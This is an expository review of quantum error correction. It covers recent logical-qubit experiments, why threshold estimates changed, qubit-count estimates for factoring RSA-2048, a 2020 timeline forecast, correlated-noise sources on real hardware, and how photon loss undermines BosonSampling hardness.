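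The strongest result since then comes from trapped ions. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, ran colour codes on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Colour codes are related to the surface code, and each of their checks involves four or six qubits. At distances 3, 5 and 7, the logical error rates were about 550, 38 and 5 per million cycles. That gives a Λ of about 12, so each step in distance cut the error rate by a factor nearly six times as large as on Google's chip.

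The figure for distance 7 is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be from three to nine per million. An error floor at one in ten million would not have shown up. The team did find some direct support for the theorem's premise about correlations, since the results of parity checks were correlated only within the same cycle or between neighbouring ones, but this evidence covers only runs of 20 cycles.

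The same team tested logical gates as well as memory. They ran random sequences of Clifford gates, a family that includes flips, sign changes and the controlled-NOT (CNOT), which flips one qubit if another is 1. Bare qubits had about 950 errors per million two-qubit operations, distance-3 codes about 700, and distance-5 codes about 70, less than a tenth of the bare rate. A distance-7 code would have needed more qubits than Helios has.

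An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs other gates too. The usual way to perform them is with specially prepared ancillas called magic states. Lavasani and colleagues did not test magic states. They also decoded all their data after the experiment, whereas gates that use magic states need decoding while the program runs.

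Logical gates are at an earlier stage on superconducting chips. A team led from the University of Science and Technology of China performed three of them on a 107-qubit processor by merging, splitting and reshaping patches of surface code. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, report average fidelities of 0.643 for the CNOT and about 0.85 for the two single-qubit gates, where 1 is perfect. The logical CNOT was far less accurate than the chip's physical two-qubit gates, which fail about 0.5% of the time, though part of the shortfall comes from preparing and reading out the states. The experiment shows that the operations can work, but it doesn't test whether larger codes improve them, because all the patches had distance 3.

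Kan, Hoyt and colleagues, working outside IBM, ran a surface-code memory on one of its processors through the cloud (*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, 2026). A surface code has one distance for flips and another for sign changes. They raised one, the distance that protected the stored state, from 3 to 6 and kept the other at 3. The error rate fell from about 0.5% to a little over 0.2% per cycle, and Λ was 1.68 for one type of error and 1.85 for the other.

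This is weaker evidence than Google's, because a working logical qubit needs protection against both types of error at once. When Kan and colleagues set the other distance to 5, Λ fell to 1.37 for one type and to 1.03, almost no improvement, for the other. In short runs, the distance-6 code made less than half as many errors per cycle as the distance-3 code, but after 60 cycles its advantage had fallen to a factor of about 1.2.

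The early proofs of the threshold theorem used codes inside codes, and a Google team has now tried a small version on a flat chip. In *Stitched surface codes*, Shalby, Bourassa and colleagues (2026) joined four surface-code patches and treated each as one qubit of an outer code that stored two logical qubits. When they raised the distance from 4 to 6, the chance of an error in either logical qubit fell from 5.8% to 3.9% per cycle, a factor of 1.52.

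The outer code can detect that one patch has failed but cannot alone identify which one, so the decoder must use the patches' own syndromes to locate the error. The stitched layout should eventually need fewer qubits than separate patches, but according to the team's simulations, only at lower physical error rates than their chip achieved. Like the IBM experiment, this one tested only memory.

The theory's main qualitative claims have held up well. Checks can find errors without destroying the data, larger codes do better below a threshold and worse above it, and a logical qubit can outlast every part it contains. Experimenters have seen error suppression in two very different kinds of hardware and several kinds of code. None of these experiments comes close to testing the theorem's full claim, which is that computations of any length can be made reliable. A test would require a complete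 set of logical gates that keep improving as the code grows, with decoding done during the run.

### Why the thresholds rose

The numbers attached to the theory have a more mixed record. Most of the rise in threshold estimates came within a decade:

| Year | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about $10^{-6}$ | Aharonov and Ben-Or's estimate for nested codes |
| 2006 | $2.73\times10^{-5}$ | Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill's proof for nested codes |
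| Before the 2006 proof | about 3% | Knill's numerical evidence for a different scheme |
| 2006 | about 0.75% | Calculations for the surface code |
| 2010 | 1.1% to 1.4% | Simulations of the surface code under several error models |

Part of the rise comes from the difference between proof and simulation. A proof has to cover every arrangement of faults its premises allow, including very unlucky ones, so it gives an error rate that is certainly low enough. A simulation draws faults at random and counts how often the code fails. This is one reason Knill's figure was so far above the proven bound.

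Better codes also helped. The bound proved in 2006 corresponds to about 37,000 harmful pairs of faults in a gadget. Faults have fewer ways to combine in the surface code, because each of its checks involves at most four data qubits and takes four layers of two-qubit gates.

The decoder also affects Λ. In Google's experiment, replacing one good decoder with another raised Λ from 2.04 to 2.14 on the same measurements, which had the same effect as raising the threshold by 5%.

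Experiments on hardware have since shown that the early threshold values were conservative. On Helios, unencoded two-qubit operations fail about once in a thousand times, a rate 35 times the threshold that Aliferis and colleagues proved in 2006, yet the colour codes still reduced errors twelvefold at each step. This is consistent with the proof, which gave a lower bound for a different code.

The later figure of 1% can mislead in the opposite direction, because it combines several error rates into one. On Lin and colleagues' chip, two-qubit gates fail only 0.5% of the time, which taken alone would put the chip comfortably below the threshold. But measuring a qubit, or leaving it idle during a measurement, introduces errors about 1% of the time. Their simulations suggest that physical error rates would have to fall by about half before larger codes clearly improved their logical gates.

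### The cost of breaking RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption that is secure only while nobody can factor a particular 617-digit number. Shor's algorithm could factor it on a large enough quantum computer, and theorists have repeatedly estimated how large that computer must be. Their estimates depend on the algorithm and the error-correcting code as well as the hardware.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the qubit estimate to under one million. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) lists the techniques behind the reduction, including a different way of doing the arithmetic, a less resource-intensive method of preparing magic states called cultivation, and "yoked" surface codes, which add an outer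 code to patches of surface code so that each logical qubit needs fewer physical ones.

The 2026 estimates go lower still, though mostly by asking for different hardware:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid with the surface code |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Flat grid with the surface code |
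| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | Under 100,000 | 1 month | Long-range connections between qubits |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Qubits that never suffer flips |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) | 1 million | 2.66 days | Gidney's surface-code model |

The last row is the fairest comparison with 2025 because its estimate assumes the same model of the machine and gets its time savings from using fewer Toffoli gates, the three-qubit gates that do most of the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm. Gidney and Ekerå's design needed 2.7 billion of them, and the newest circuits need slightly under one billion.

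The smaller machines have harder requirements. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, in a pattern that does not fit on a flat chip, and that its codes still lack efficient decoders and extensive simulations. Such a machine could be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. The estimate of 23,000 uses cat qubits, which are superconducting devices designed to make flips very rare. It assumes that flips never happen, an idealization like independent noise, so its accuracy depends on how rare they are in practice.

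Even the conservative estimates depend heavily on the physical error rate. Designers commonly assume that one operation in a thousand fails, which is about a tenth of the surface-code threshold and gives a Λ of around 10. Suppose a program needs a logical error rate of $10^{-12}$ and the constant $A$ in the surface-code law is 0.1. A Λ of 10 then requires distance 21, or 881 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google's measured Λ of 2.14 would require distance 67, or 8,977 physical qubits, about ten times as many.

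*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) calculates this effect for the whole factoring problem. With error rates measured on superconducting chips, its model gives a median requirement for RSA-2048 of about 4.6 times the usual single figure, and the top of the 90% interval is about forty times the bottom. The fall from 20 million qubits to one million therefore reflects real progress in algorithms and codes, but it is a poor guide to how many qubits factoring would take at today's error rates.

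Proven thresholds were far too low because they came from worst-case arguments about the codes theorists had at the time. Early resource estimates were too high because theorists kept finding methods that needed fewer resources. Simulations of Google's real chips predicted better performance than the chips achieved because they left out some of the noise, and a qubit count calculated at an assumed error rate can be too low for a similar reason. To tell which way a number from sound theory is likely to be wrong, it helps to know whether it is a worst-case bound or a prediction from a model that may be incomplete.

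### A forecast from 2020

Jaime Sevilla and Moreno wrote a 2019 paper on whether quantum computers would matter to AI alignment, and Sevilla also tried to predict when the computers would arrive. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) collected the qubit counts and two-qubit error rates of machines dating back to 2003. They assumed that the records for superconducting devices on both measures would keep improving exponentially.

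To combine the two trends, they defined a score called generalized logical qubits. For a machine with $N$ physical qubits and a two-qubit error rate $p$, it is

$$N\left[4\,\frac{\log(\sqrt{10}\,p/p_L)}{\log(p_{\text{th}}/p)}+1\right]^{-2},$$

where $p_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold of 1% and $p_L$ is a target logical error rate of $10^{-18}$. The score is roughly the number of logical qubits of that quality the machine could support with the surface code, and it can be a fraction. A score of 1 counted as a proof of concept for fault tolerance, and a score of 4,100 as the ability to break RSA-2048.

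Sevilla and Riedel's model gave a 90% chance that the proof of concept would come between early 2026 and early 2033, with a median of early 2030. For breaking RSA-2048, the range was mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. They considered these dates optimistic because the model ignored the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality, and because exponential progress might not last. Many specialists expected faster progress, and half of the experts in a survey the paper cites thought it likely that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2035.

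The model gave less than a 5% chance of success before 2026. Google's 2024 experiment did not prove this forecast too slow, because it does not meet the forecast's definition of success. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula requires 3,969 physical qubits for a score of 1, and a chip with 105 qubits would score about 0.03. Google showed that errors fall as codes grow, but the forecast was about a machine large enough to push them down to $10^{-18}$. None of the machines described above is near that size, so as of December 2026 the first prediction is still open, and its range has only just begun.

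The prediction about RSA-2048 has held up less well because Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress but held the algorithms and error-correcting codes fixed. Within five years, theorists had cut the size of the required machine by a factor of about twenty. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a score of 4,100 corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate. Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million, which corresponds to a score of about 250. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between the forecast's two median dates reaches that score around 2043, about seven years before the original median.

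## Where did real noise differ from the models?

The threshold theorem gives no guarantee if single events can damage many qubits at once. Google's engineers found such events on their chips before their surface code worked below the threshold. They and others also found that qubits leave their two working states, disturb their neighbours and drift together. Some of these problems kept the logical error rate from falling below a certain level, while others only made the machine somewhat worse than predicted.

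### Bursts from radiation

Experimenters look for rare errors with repetition codes because these codes need few qubits. A distance-29 repetition code needs 57 qubits, while a surface code of the same distance would need 1,681. A long repetition code suppresses ordinary errors so strongly that any remaining failures probably have an unusual cause.

*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports a run of 25 million cycles with a distance-25 repetition code on an earlier Google chip. The logical error rate levelled off at $1.7\times10^{-6}$ per cycle. Excluding the runs around one high-energy event lowers the rate to $1.6\times10^{-7}$, so that event accounted for about nine tenths of the failures. Such events occurred roughly every ten seconds. With a floor near $10^{-6}$, a program of a billion cycles would have about a thousand logical errors, however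 large its code.

*Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes how the damage spreads. Ionizing radiation hits the chip and sends vibrations through it. These break up the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor, leaving loose excitations called quasiparticles. Every qubit contains a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two pieces of superconductor. A quasiparticle that tunnels through the barrier readily absorbs the qubit's energy, and the qubit falls from 1 to 0. On the older chips, these errors continued for about 25 milliseconds, or some 25,000 cycles of error correction, and affected many qubits together.

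No decoder could do much about that, so Google's engineers redesigned the junctions. They used superconductors with different energy gaps on the two sides, which creates an energy barrier that quasiparticles cannot cross once they have cooled. This technique, called gap engineering, doesn't block radiation, but it stops most of the tunnelling.

The team then looked for a new floor by running a distance-29 repetition code for $2\times10^{10}$ cycles, or 5.5 hours, as *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* describes. Between distances 5 and 11, each step in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off near $10^{-10}$. That was about ten thousand times lower than the old floor, but still many orders of magnitude above the law's prediction for the largest codes.

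Six bursts of errors caused the failures at the highest code distances. They came about once an hour, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits and dying away over about 400 microseconds. These bursts were much rarer and shorter than the old ones, and in 2024 the team did not know what caused them. In a milder problem, one or two checks suddenly began detecting errors at more than three times their usual rate.

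To find the cause, Kurilovich and colleagues, also at Google, monitored 60 qubits at once. Every five microseconds they tested each qubit for lost energy and for phase errors, which are unwanted changes in the relative phase of the two terms in its state. In two hours they recorded 101 bursts, an average of one every 71 seconds. Energy loss lasted only about ten microseconds, but the qubits' frequencies fell by up to 3 MHz and took about a millisecond to recover. Quasiparticles near a junction lower the qubit's frequency even if they never cross the junction, so gap engineering had not removed this effect. On the older chips, the much stronger energy loss had hidden the drop in frequency.

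A shift of 1 MHz lasting one microsecond adds a full turn to a qubit's phase. All the affected qubits shift downwards together, so their phase errors coincide. To test the effect on error correction, the team ran a repetition code on part of the chip and monitored the qubits beside it. The bursts of detected errors in the code matched the phase errors in timing, shape and duration, and outlasted the energy loss. Impacts that affected more than half the qubits came about every 22 minutes, comparable to the hourly bursts of 2024. Kurilovich and colleagues call their mechanism a "plausible explanation" for the $10^{-10}$ floor. That wording seems fair, since they did not repeat the long run to see whether the floor moved.

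The team found a partial remedy in echo pulses, which flip a qubit halfway through a waiting period so that the phase it picks up in the second half cancels the phase from the first. This works when the qubit's frequency barely changes during the wait, as was the case here. When the team deliberately shifted every qubit by 1 MHz, the share of checks reporting an error rose by 17% in the original circuit and by only 2% in one with better-placed echoes. After real impacts, error bursts in the improved circuit lasted about ten microseconds. The team warns that this method may not carry over directly to other codes.

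It is also unclear how badly such a burst would damage a large surface code. Thirty qubits are more than half of a distance-29 repetition code but only a small patch of a distance-25 surface code, which has 1,249 qubits. A large enough code might survive losing a patch that size for a few hundred cycles. But some impacts Kurilovich and colleagues recorded covered most of their array, so nobody knows how far they would have spread on a larger chip.

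### Leakage

Each qubit in these chips is a circuit with more than two energy levels. The lowest two serve as 0 and 1, and a qubit that ends up in a higher one has leaked. Threshold proofs can treat leakage as another kind of fault, but the simplest models assume that faults are brief and local. A leaked qubit can stay leaked for many cycles, scrambling the parity checks around it the whole time.

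Signs of this appeared in 2022. Over 25 cycles on Google's earlier chip, the share of checks that detected an error rose by 12% in the distance-5 code and by 8% in the distance-3 codes. The team attributed the rise to data qubits that had leaked and not come back. A simulation with only ordinary random errors underpredicted how often pairs of checks detected errors together. Adding leakage and unwanted interactions between qubits brought the simulation closer to the data.

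The 2024 chips cleared leakage in every cycle by moving it from each data qubit to a neighbour that the machine then reset. The team ran distance-3 and distance-5 codes with and without this step. Clearing leakage reduced the share of checks reporting an error by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%. If errors were independent and that share measured their total rate, a 12% reduction should have raised Λ by about 14%. Leakage therefore did roughly two and a half times as much harm as its contribution to the error count suggested, so ranking problems by the number of errors they produced would have understated its importance.

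Even with leakage removal, the team estimated that correlated errors contributed 17% of $1/\Lambda$ on its 72-qubit chip. These errors came from remaining leakage and from stray interactions during two-qubit gates. Removing them would raise $\Lambda$ by about a fifth. The team expects correlated errors to make up a larger share as ordinary errors become rarer.

*Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues, November 2026) supports that expectation with a different kind of test on Google's 105-qubit chip. Many logical gates on surface codes depend on the combined result of a set of parity checks. If the machine misreads that result, the gate fails even if the stored data are fine. Repeating the checks protects against this, so the relevant distance is the number of cycles, not the width of the patch. In a "stability experiment",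 the team measures a set of checks whose combined result it knows in advance and counts how often the decoder gets it wrong. A patch only three data qubits wide can reveal very rare errors this way if it runs for enough cycles.

On that smallest patch, each additional cycle at first cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2.5, but after fewer than ten cycles that factor fell to about 1.1. Larger patches showed the same slowdown. The cause was another form of leakage. The chip's removal step cleared qubits from the second excited state, the level just above 1, but was not designed to clear the third. Qubits occasionally heated up to that level and disrupted the neighbouring checks for 10 to 15 cycles.

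The evidence for this explanation is strong. The team measured the heating rates separately, put them into a simulation with no adjustable parameters, and reproduced the failure rates for every patch size. It also examined 21 runs that had failed in the suspicious way. Just over half ended with the suspect qubit in the third excited state, and none ended with it in the second.

Memory experiments at distance 7 had shown little sign of the problem. The team calculates that, if left alone, it would become the main source of error in logical gates at around distance 11 to 13, which requires a much bigger chip. They can avoid this with a "walking" circuit, in which data qubits and ancillas keep swapping roles so that the machine regularly resets every qubit. After 60 cycles, this brought the failure rate down by two orders of magnitude, to at most $3.2\times10^{-8}$. At ten cycles, however, the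 walking circuit failed about ten times as often as the ordinary one. A single radiation burst ultimately limited the walking circuit's performance.

### Crosstalk and noise with memory

In the simplest models, each gate has its own error rate, which stays the same whatever else the machine is doing. Real machines can also have crosstalk, which is any unwanted influence of one qubit, or of the signals controlling it, on another. On many superconducting chips, for example, a qubit's frequency depends slightly on whether its neighbour is 0 or 1, even when no gate is running.

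van der Meer, Serra-Peralta and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent versus stochastic error injection on a repetition-code logical qubit*, give an idea of the size of the effect on a 17-qubit chip in Delft. When they ran one parity check by itself, it reported an error about 10% of the time. With the rest of the code running around it, the figure was about 20%. They attribute the increase mainly to errors that depend on the neighbours' states. Adding up the error rates of parts tested alone would therefore have given much too hopeful a forecast for this chip.

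Crosstalk can also give noise a memory, because information that leaks from one qubit into another can later return. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for this on IBM processors in *Probing Qubit Noise with a Channel-Resolved Post-Markovian Master Equation*. They prepared a qubit in one of two states and left it idle. Noise without memory can only make the two states harder to tell apart over time, but in these experiments the states sometimes became easier to tell apart again. Correlations between neighbouring qubits rose and fell over similar periods, which suggests that the neighbours were storing some of the lost information.

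Models can include these effects and stay manageable. In *Sparse Non-Markovian Noise Modeling of Transmon-Based Multi-Qubit Operations*, Oda, Schultz and colleagues (2024) studied 39 qubits on seven IBM devices. Their model has ten parameters per qubit and three per pair, and covers fluctuations that persist over time, crosstalk and microscopic defects in the material. They tested it on a program that finds the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. The model's predictions were within 0.5% of the hardware's results, and IBM's default noise models were about seven times less accurate. This was a small calculation without error correction, so it doesn't show how much noise that persists over time would matter to a large error-correcting code.

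Noise with memory also makes the $p$ in the threshold formulas harder to define. *Limitations to Gate-Error Virtualization from Temporally Correlated Nonclassical Noise*, a theoretical conference abstract, analyses one idling qubit protected by echo pulses and finds that its error can depend strongly on earlier operations. A single error rate per gate is then at best an average over different sequences of earlier operations. Kaur, Roy and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning non-Markovian noise on a quantum processor* that the figures manufacturers usually give, such as coherence times and gate errors, don't capture memory at all. Measuring it fully takes 156 different circuits for each qubit and set of waiting times. They trained a neural network that estimates the amount of memory well from 12 circuits, which would make routine checks on a large chip more practical.

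All of this is consistent with the threshold theorem, whose later versions allow for noise with memory if it is weak enough. So far, moderate memory and crosstalk have lowered Λ and made forecasts less accurate, but larger codes have still done better than smaller ones. Google's chip was also fairly steady over 15 hours. In 16 repetitions, with the team recalibrating after every four, Λ averaged 2.18 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

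### Correlated noise in silicon

Another kind of qubit stores information in the spin of a single electron in silicon. These qubits sit only about 100 nanometres apart, so millions might fit on one chip, but anything that disturbs one is likely to disturb the next too. In *Scaling of silicon spin qubits under correlated noise*, Rojas-Arias, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) tracked the frequencies of a row of five such qubits for about 24 hours and found two sources of correlated noise with very different consequences.

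One source of noise was the magnet that supplies the steady field spin qubits need. Its field was slowly weakening, which lowered the qubits' frequencies by about 8 Hz every second. The drift reaches every qubit in the field, so moving them apart doesn't help. The researchers calculated that under perfectly correlated noise of this kind, going from a single qubit to a distance-15 surface code with 225 data qubits would improve the error rate less than a hundredfold, even with perfect parity checks. They conclude that global drift sets a hard lower limit on the logical error rate.

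The other source was electrical. Tiny defects in the oxide layers above the qubits switch between two states, and each switch shifts the frequencies of nearby qubits. The resulting correlations faded over about 81 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring qubits. When the researchers used a gate voltage to move two qubits from 108 to 137 nanometres apart, the average correlation between them fell from 0.57 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect correlation. But each qubit also moved closer to its other neighbour and became more correlated with it.

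In the researchers' calculations, correlations of 0.57 do little harm, despite violating the assumption of independence, because they are short-ranged. A repetition code laid out in a line would reach a logical error rate of $10^{-10}$ at distance 13, the same distance as with independent noise. In a two-dimensional layout, where qubits have more close neighbours, it would need distance 15. These figures assume perfect checks and a physical error rate of 1%, and they come from a model fitted to five qubits. At the largest separations, the measured correlations were slightly higher than the model predicts, which might matter for a bigger array.

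The magnet is in principle the more serious threat, but it is probably easier to fix. The team found the drift in four of six refrigerators with similar magnets. Swapping magnets between refrigerators showed that the drift moved with the magnet. Engineers can buy a more stable magnet, correct the steady part of the drift in software, or encode each qubit in a pair of spins that a uniform field affects equally.

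### When the simulation was too pessimistic

Most of these surprises made the machines worse than the models, but at least one, involving coherent errors, may have made them better. In a coherent error, a gate turns a qubit slightly too far in the same direction every time. Such errors can build up faster than random ones because their amplitudes add. Parity checks partly interrupt this build-up.

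In June 2026 van der Meer and colleagues directly compared fixed rotation errors with random flips of matching strength. They ran distance-3 and distance-5 repetition codes for ten cycles, adding errors of one kind or the other to the data qubits and ancillas in each cycle. Loading enough random circuits onto the hardware would have taken too long, so they ran circuits with set numbers of flips and weighted the results by how often each number would occur by chance.

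Simulations by van der Meer and colleagues predicted that the fixed rotations would raise the chance of a logical error by one to two percentage points more than the random flips. In the experiment they saw no difference for either code. But the measurements were uncertain by about two percentage points, as large as the predicted effect, and they do not claim that the difference is absent.

More detailed simulations narrowed the disagreement for the distance-3 code, but for the distance-5 code they still predicted a difference of about two points. The researchers suspect that small drifts in the qubits' frequencies scramble the phases of the added rotations, which stops the rotations from building up and partly protects the code from them. A simulation showed that this could happen, but nobody has tested it on the device.

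*Simulating Quantum Error Correction beyond Pauli Stochastic Errors* (2026), however, finds that coherent errors generally raise the logical error rate of a surface code, especially near the threshold. But sometimes coherent errors from different sources cancel within a round of checks, and a model that replaces them with random errors then overestimates the logical error rate.

### Making the noise fit the theorem

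Engineers can change the hardware to make its errors closer to the local, short-lived ones that codes handle well, as they did with gap engineering, leakage removal and a steadier magnet. Removing error bursts was the only option that could work in general. Proving that codes tolerate larger bursts would not have been enough, because no proof can protect a code from a burst that damages all its qubits.

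Protection of this kind may be impractical to apply everywhere. In *Circuit-aware protection against burst errors in lattice surgery*, Kim (2026) simulated where it would help most during a logical CNOT gate. Some parity checks matter more than others while patches of surface code are merging. At distance 9, giving the most important checks the better-protected ancillas reduced the extra risk from an impact by 38%, compared with protecting the same number of ancillas based on position alone. At distance 13, the simulations did not establish an advantage, and nobody has yet tested the underlying impact model on a device.

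Operators can also use software to make errors look more random. In randomized compiling, they insert random flips and sign changes before each layer of gates and undo them afterwards. The program's result stays the same, but an unwanted rotation that always went the same way now goes one way in some runs and the opposite way in others. Averaged over many runs, it acts like a random error.

Brillant, Rajmohan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Correlations as a Resource in Pauli-Twirled Circuits*, prove that for a broad class of noise this procedure also makes correlations weaker and shorter-lived. Surprisingly, the remaining correlations help in their setting. To see why, suppose a program has 100 steps and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 37% of runs have none. If, at the other extreme, they all occur in the same 1% of runs, the other 99% have none.

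That result is mainly about programs without error correction, where one error is enough to spoil a run. Bunched errors are normally bad for an error-correcting code, although Brillant and colleagues found that correlations over time still helped in a simulation of a three-qubit code. Whether correlated noise is good or bad therefore depends on what the machine is used for, and can't be determined from any single measure of correlation.

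Where noise remains correlated, a decoder can account for the correlations. For the 2024 surface-code experiment, Google's team trained its neural-network decoder further on data from the chip and tuned the other decoder to the chip's noise. Eickbusch and colleagues used the decoder's confidence to decide when to stop measuring. A leaked qubit produces a run of confusing results, which lowers the decoder's confidence. If the machine keeps measuring until that confidence recovers, the decoder usually gets the answer right. In an analysis of recorded data, this method cut the combined error in storing and reading logical information by 38% and the average time by 34%. Using it live would require decisions within about a microsecond, and unpredictable gate times would make programs harder to schedule.

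All of this depends on finding the problem first, and a test can only find events that happen while it is running. Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048 would run for about five days. If some unknown event struck at random once every five days on average and ruined the computation, it would spoil about 63% of attempts. At the same rate, a 5.5-hour test like Google's would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it.

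## Which results failed once noise was included?

If each gate in a program fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a program of 1,000 gates has about a 0.7% chance of running without an error, since $0.995^{1000}\approx0.0067$. At 10,000 gates the chance is about $10^{-22}$. Fault tolerance solves this, but for decades nobody had it, so theorists looked for tasks a machine could do without it. Researchers call a quantum processor that runs without full error correction a near-term device, or NISQ, for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum".

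A small chance of success can still be useful. In 2019 Google ran a sampling experiment on 53 qubits and announced that no ordinary computer could match it in a reasonable time. The final measurement gave the correct output in about one run in 500, as Preskill notes. If a fraction $F$ of the runs carries a signal and the rest are random, detecting the signal takes roughly $1/F^2$ runs. When $F$ is one in 500, that is 250,000 runs, which a superconducting chip can do in minutes. When $F$ is $10^{-22}$, it is $10^{44}$ runs. A near-term device with an error rate of 0.5% can therefore manage a couple of thousand gates at most.

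### BosonSampling

*The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2010) proposed a machine much simpler than a quantum computer. It sends $n$ identical photons through a network of beamsplitters (half-silvered mirrors) and phase shifters, then counts the photons at each exit. The task, BosonSampling, is to produce outcomes with the right probabilities.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the amplitude for a photon that enters at $i$ to leave at $j$. The photons are identical, so every way of matching photons to exits contributes to the result. The total amplitude is a quantity called the permanent:

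$$\text{Per}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all $n!$ matchings. For two photons that meet at a half-silvered mirror, the matrix is $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ and the permanent is $-\frac12+\frac12=0$. The photons never leave by different exits, an effect that physicists first measured in 1987. The determinant has the same terms with some signs changed, and computers calculate it easily. The permanent is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

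The hardness argument assumes, for contradiction, that an ordinary program could produce outcomes with exactly the right probabilities. The program gets its randomness from a string of random bits, so the probability of an outcome is the fraction of strings that lead to it. Theorists know how to estimate such fractions with far less computing power than #P-hard problems seem to need. The program would therefore make those problems much easier than almost anyone believes, and the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of ever harder classes of problems, would collapse to its third level.

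This version requires an exact simulation, which Aaronson and Arkhipov thought "arbitrary and unfair", because a real photon machine isn't exact either. So they also proved a second version, in which the simulated probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a small total amount. A simulator could put all its error on the one outcome that matters, so they hide the matrix of interest in a random part of a random network, where the simulator can't identify it. The second version needs two unproven conjectures about the permanents of random matrices: that they are hard to approximate, and that they are rarely very close to zero.

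The second version does allow for noise, as long as the total error stays small as the machine grows. But if each photon gets through with probability $\eta$, all $n$ get through with probability $\eta^n$. Aaronson and Arkhipov saw this problem but expected the main difficulty to be getting all the photons to arrive together. They left it to experimenters to find out whether 10 or 20 photons were feasible.

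Kalai and Kindler (2014), in *Gaussian Noise Sensitivity and BosonSampling*, calculated how noise affects the squared permanent, which determines the output probabilities. They modeled noise by replacing the matrix $X$ with $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}\,X+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,U$, where $U$ is a fresh random matrix. They split the squared permanent into polynomial pieces of degree 0, 2, 4, up to $2n$, and found that every piece has the same weight. Noise multiplies the piece of degree $2k$ by $(1-\epsilon)^k$. At 5% noise, the piece of degree 2 keeps 95% of its size and the piece of degree 200 keeps 0.6%. The noisy squared permanent is therefore close to a low-degree polynomial, which an ordinary computer can evaluate efficiently.

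By Kalai and Kindler's formula, at 5% noise the correlation between noisy and ideal values is 0.96 for 20 photons, 0.69 for 80 and 0.35 for 320, so small experiments would hardly reveal the effect of noise. Their theorem concerns individual permanents, and they wrote that it "suggests" rather than "asserts" that ordinary computers can simulate the whole noisy experiment.

Twelve years later, Lim (2026) proved in *Boson sampling is fragile to loss* that, for any fixed rate of photon loss, however small, a simulation of the whole experiment runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the machine's size. If each photon survives with probability $\eta$, a correlation among $h$ particular photons survives with probability $\eta^h$, because all $h$ of them must survive. The simulation can therefore ignore correlations among more than some number $L$ of photons. The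 result holds on average over networks chosen uniformly at random, the same setting that the hardness argument uses.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. If half the photons get through, Lim's bound implies that correlations among up to 20 photons are enough for an error of about 0.1%. If 95% get through, as in some experiments that use atoms instead of photons, the same accuracy requires correlations among up to about 330. The computation required grows exponentially with that number, and at 95% the shortcut saves no computation for an experiment with fewer than 330 particles.

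Given the usual conjectures, BosonSampling provably stays hard to simulate classically if the average number of lost photons grows no faster than the logarithm of the number sent. This requires the loss rate to fall as the machine grows, but each source, mirror and detector loses a fixed share of the light. Shor's first fault-tolerant construction likewise needed an error rate that fell as the computation grew. Aaronson and Arkhipov's hardness theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to a photon machine that keeps growing without error correction.

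Experiments of a fixed size are a separate matter. Most large ones use Gaussian boson sampling, which replaces single photons with squeezed light, a quantum state of light that is easier to produce in quantity. The first claim that such an experiment had an advantage over ordinary computers came in 2020 from Jiuzhang 1, in China, which detected up to 76 photons. Ordinary computers can now simulate that experiment, so *Gaussian boson sampling* (Goodman, Dellios and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its comparison.

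Later machines are far larger. *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (Pan, 2025) reports up to 3,050 photon detections across 8,176 modes, or light channels, on Jiuzhang 4.0. The machine produces a sample in 25.6 microseconds. Pan estimates that the best simulation method that exploits photon loss would take more than $10^{42}$ years on the supercomputer El Capitan.

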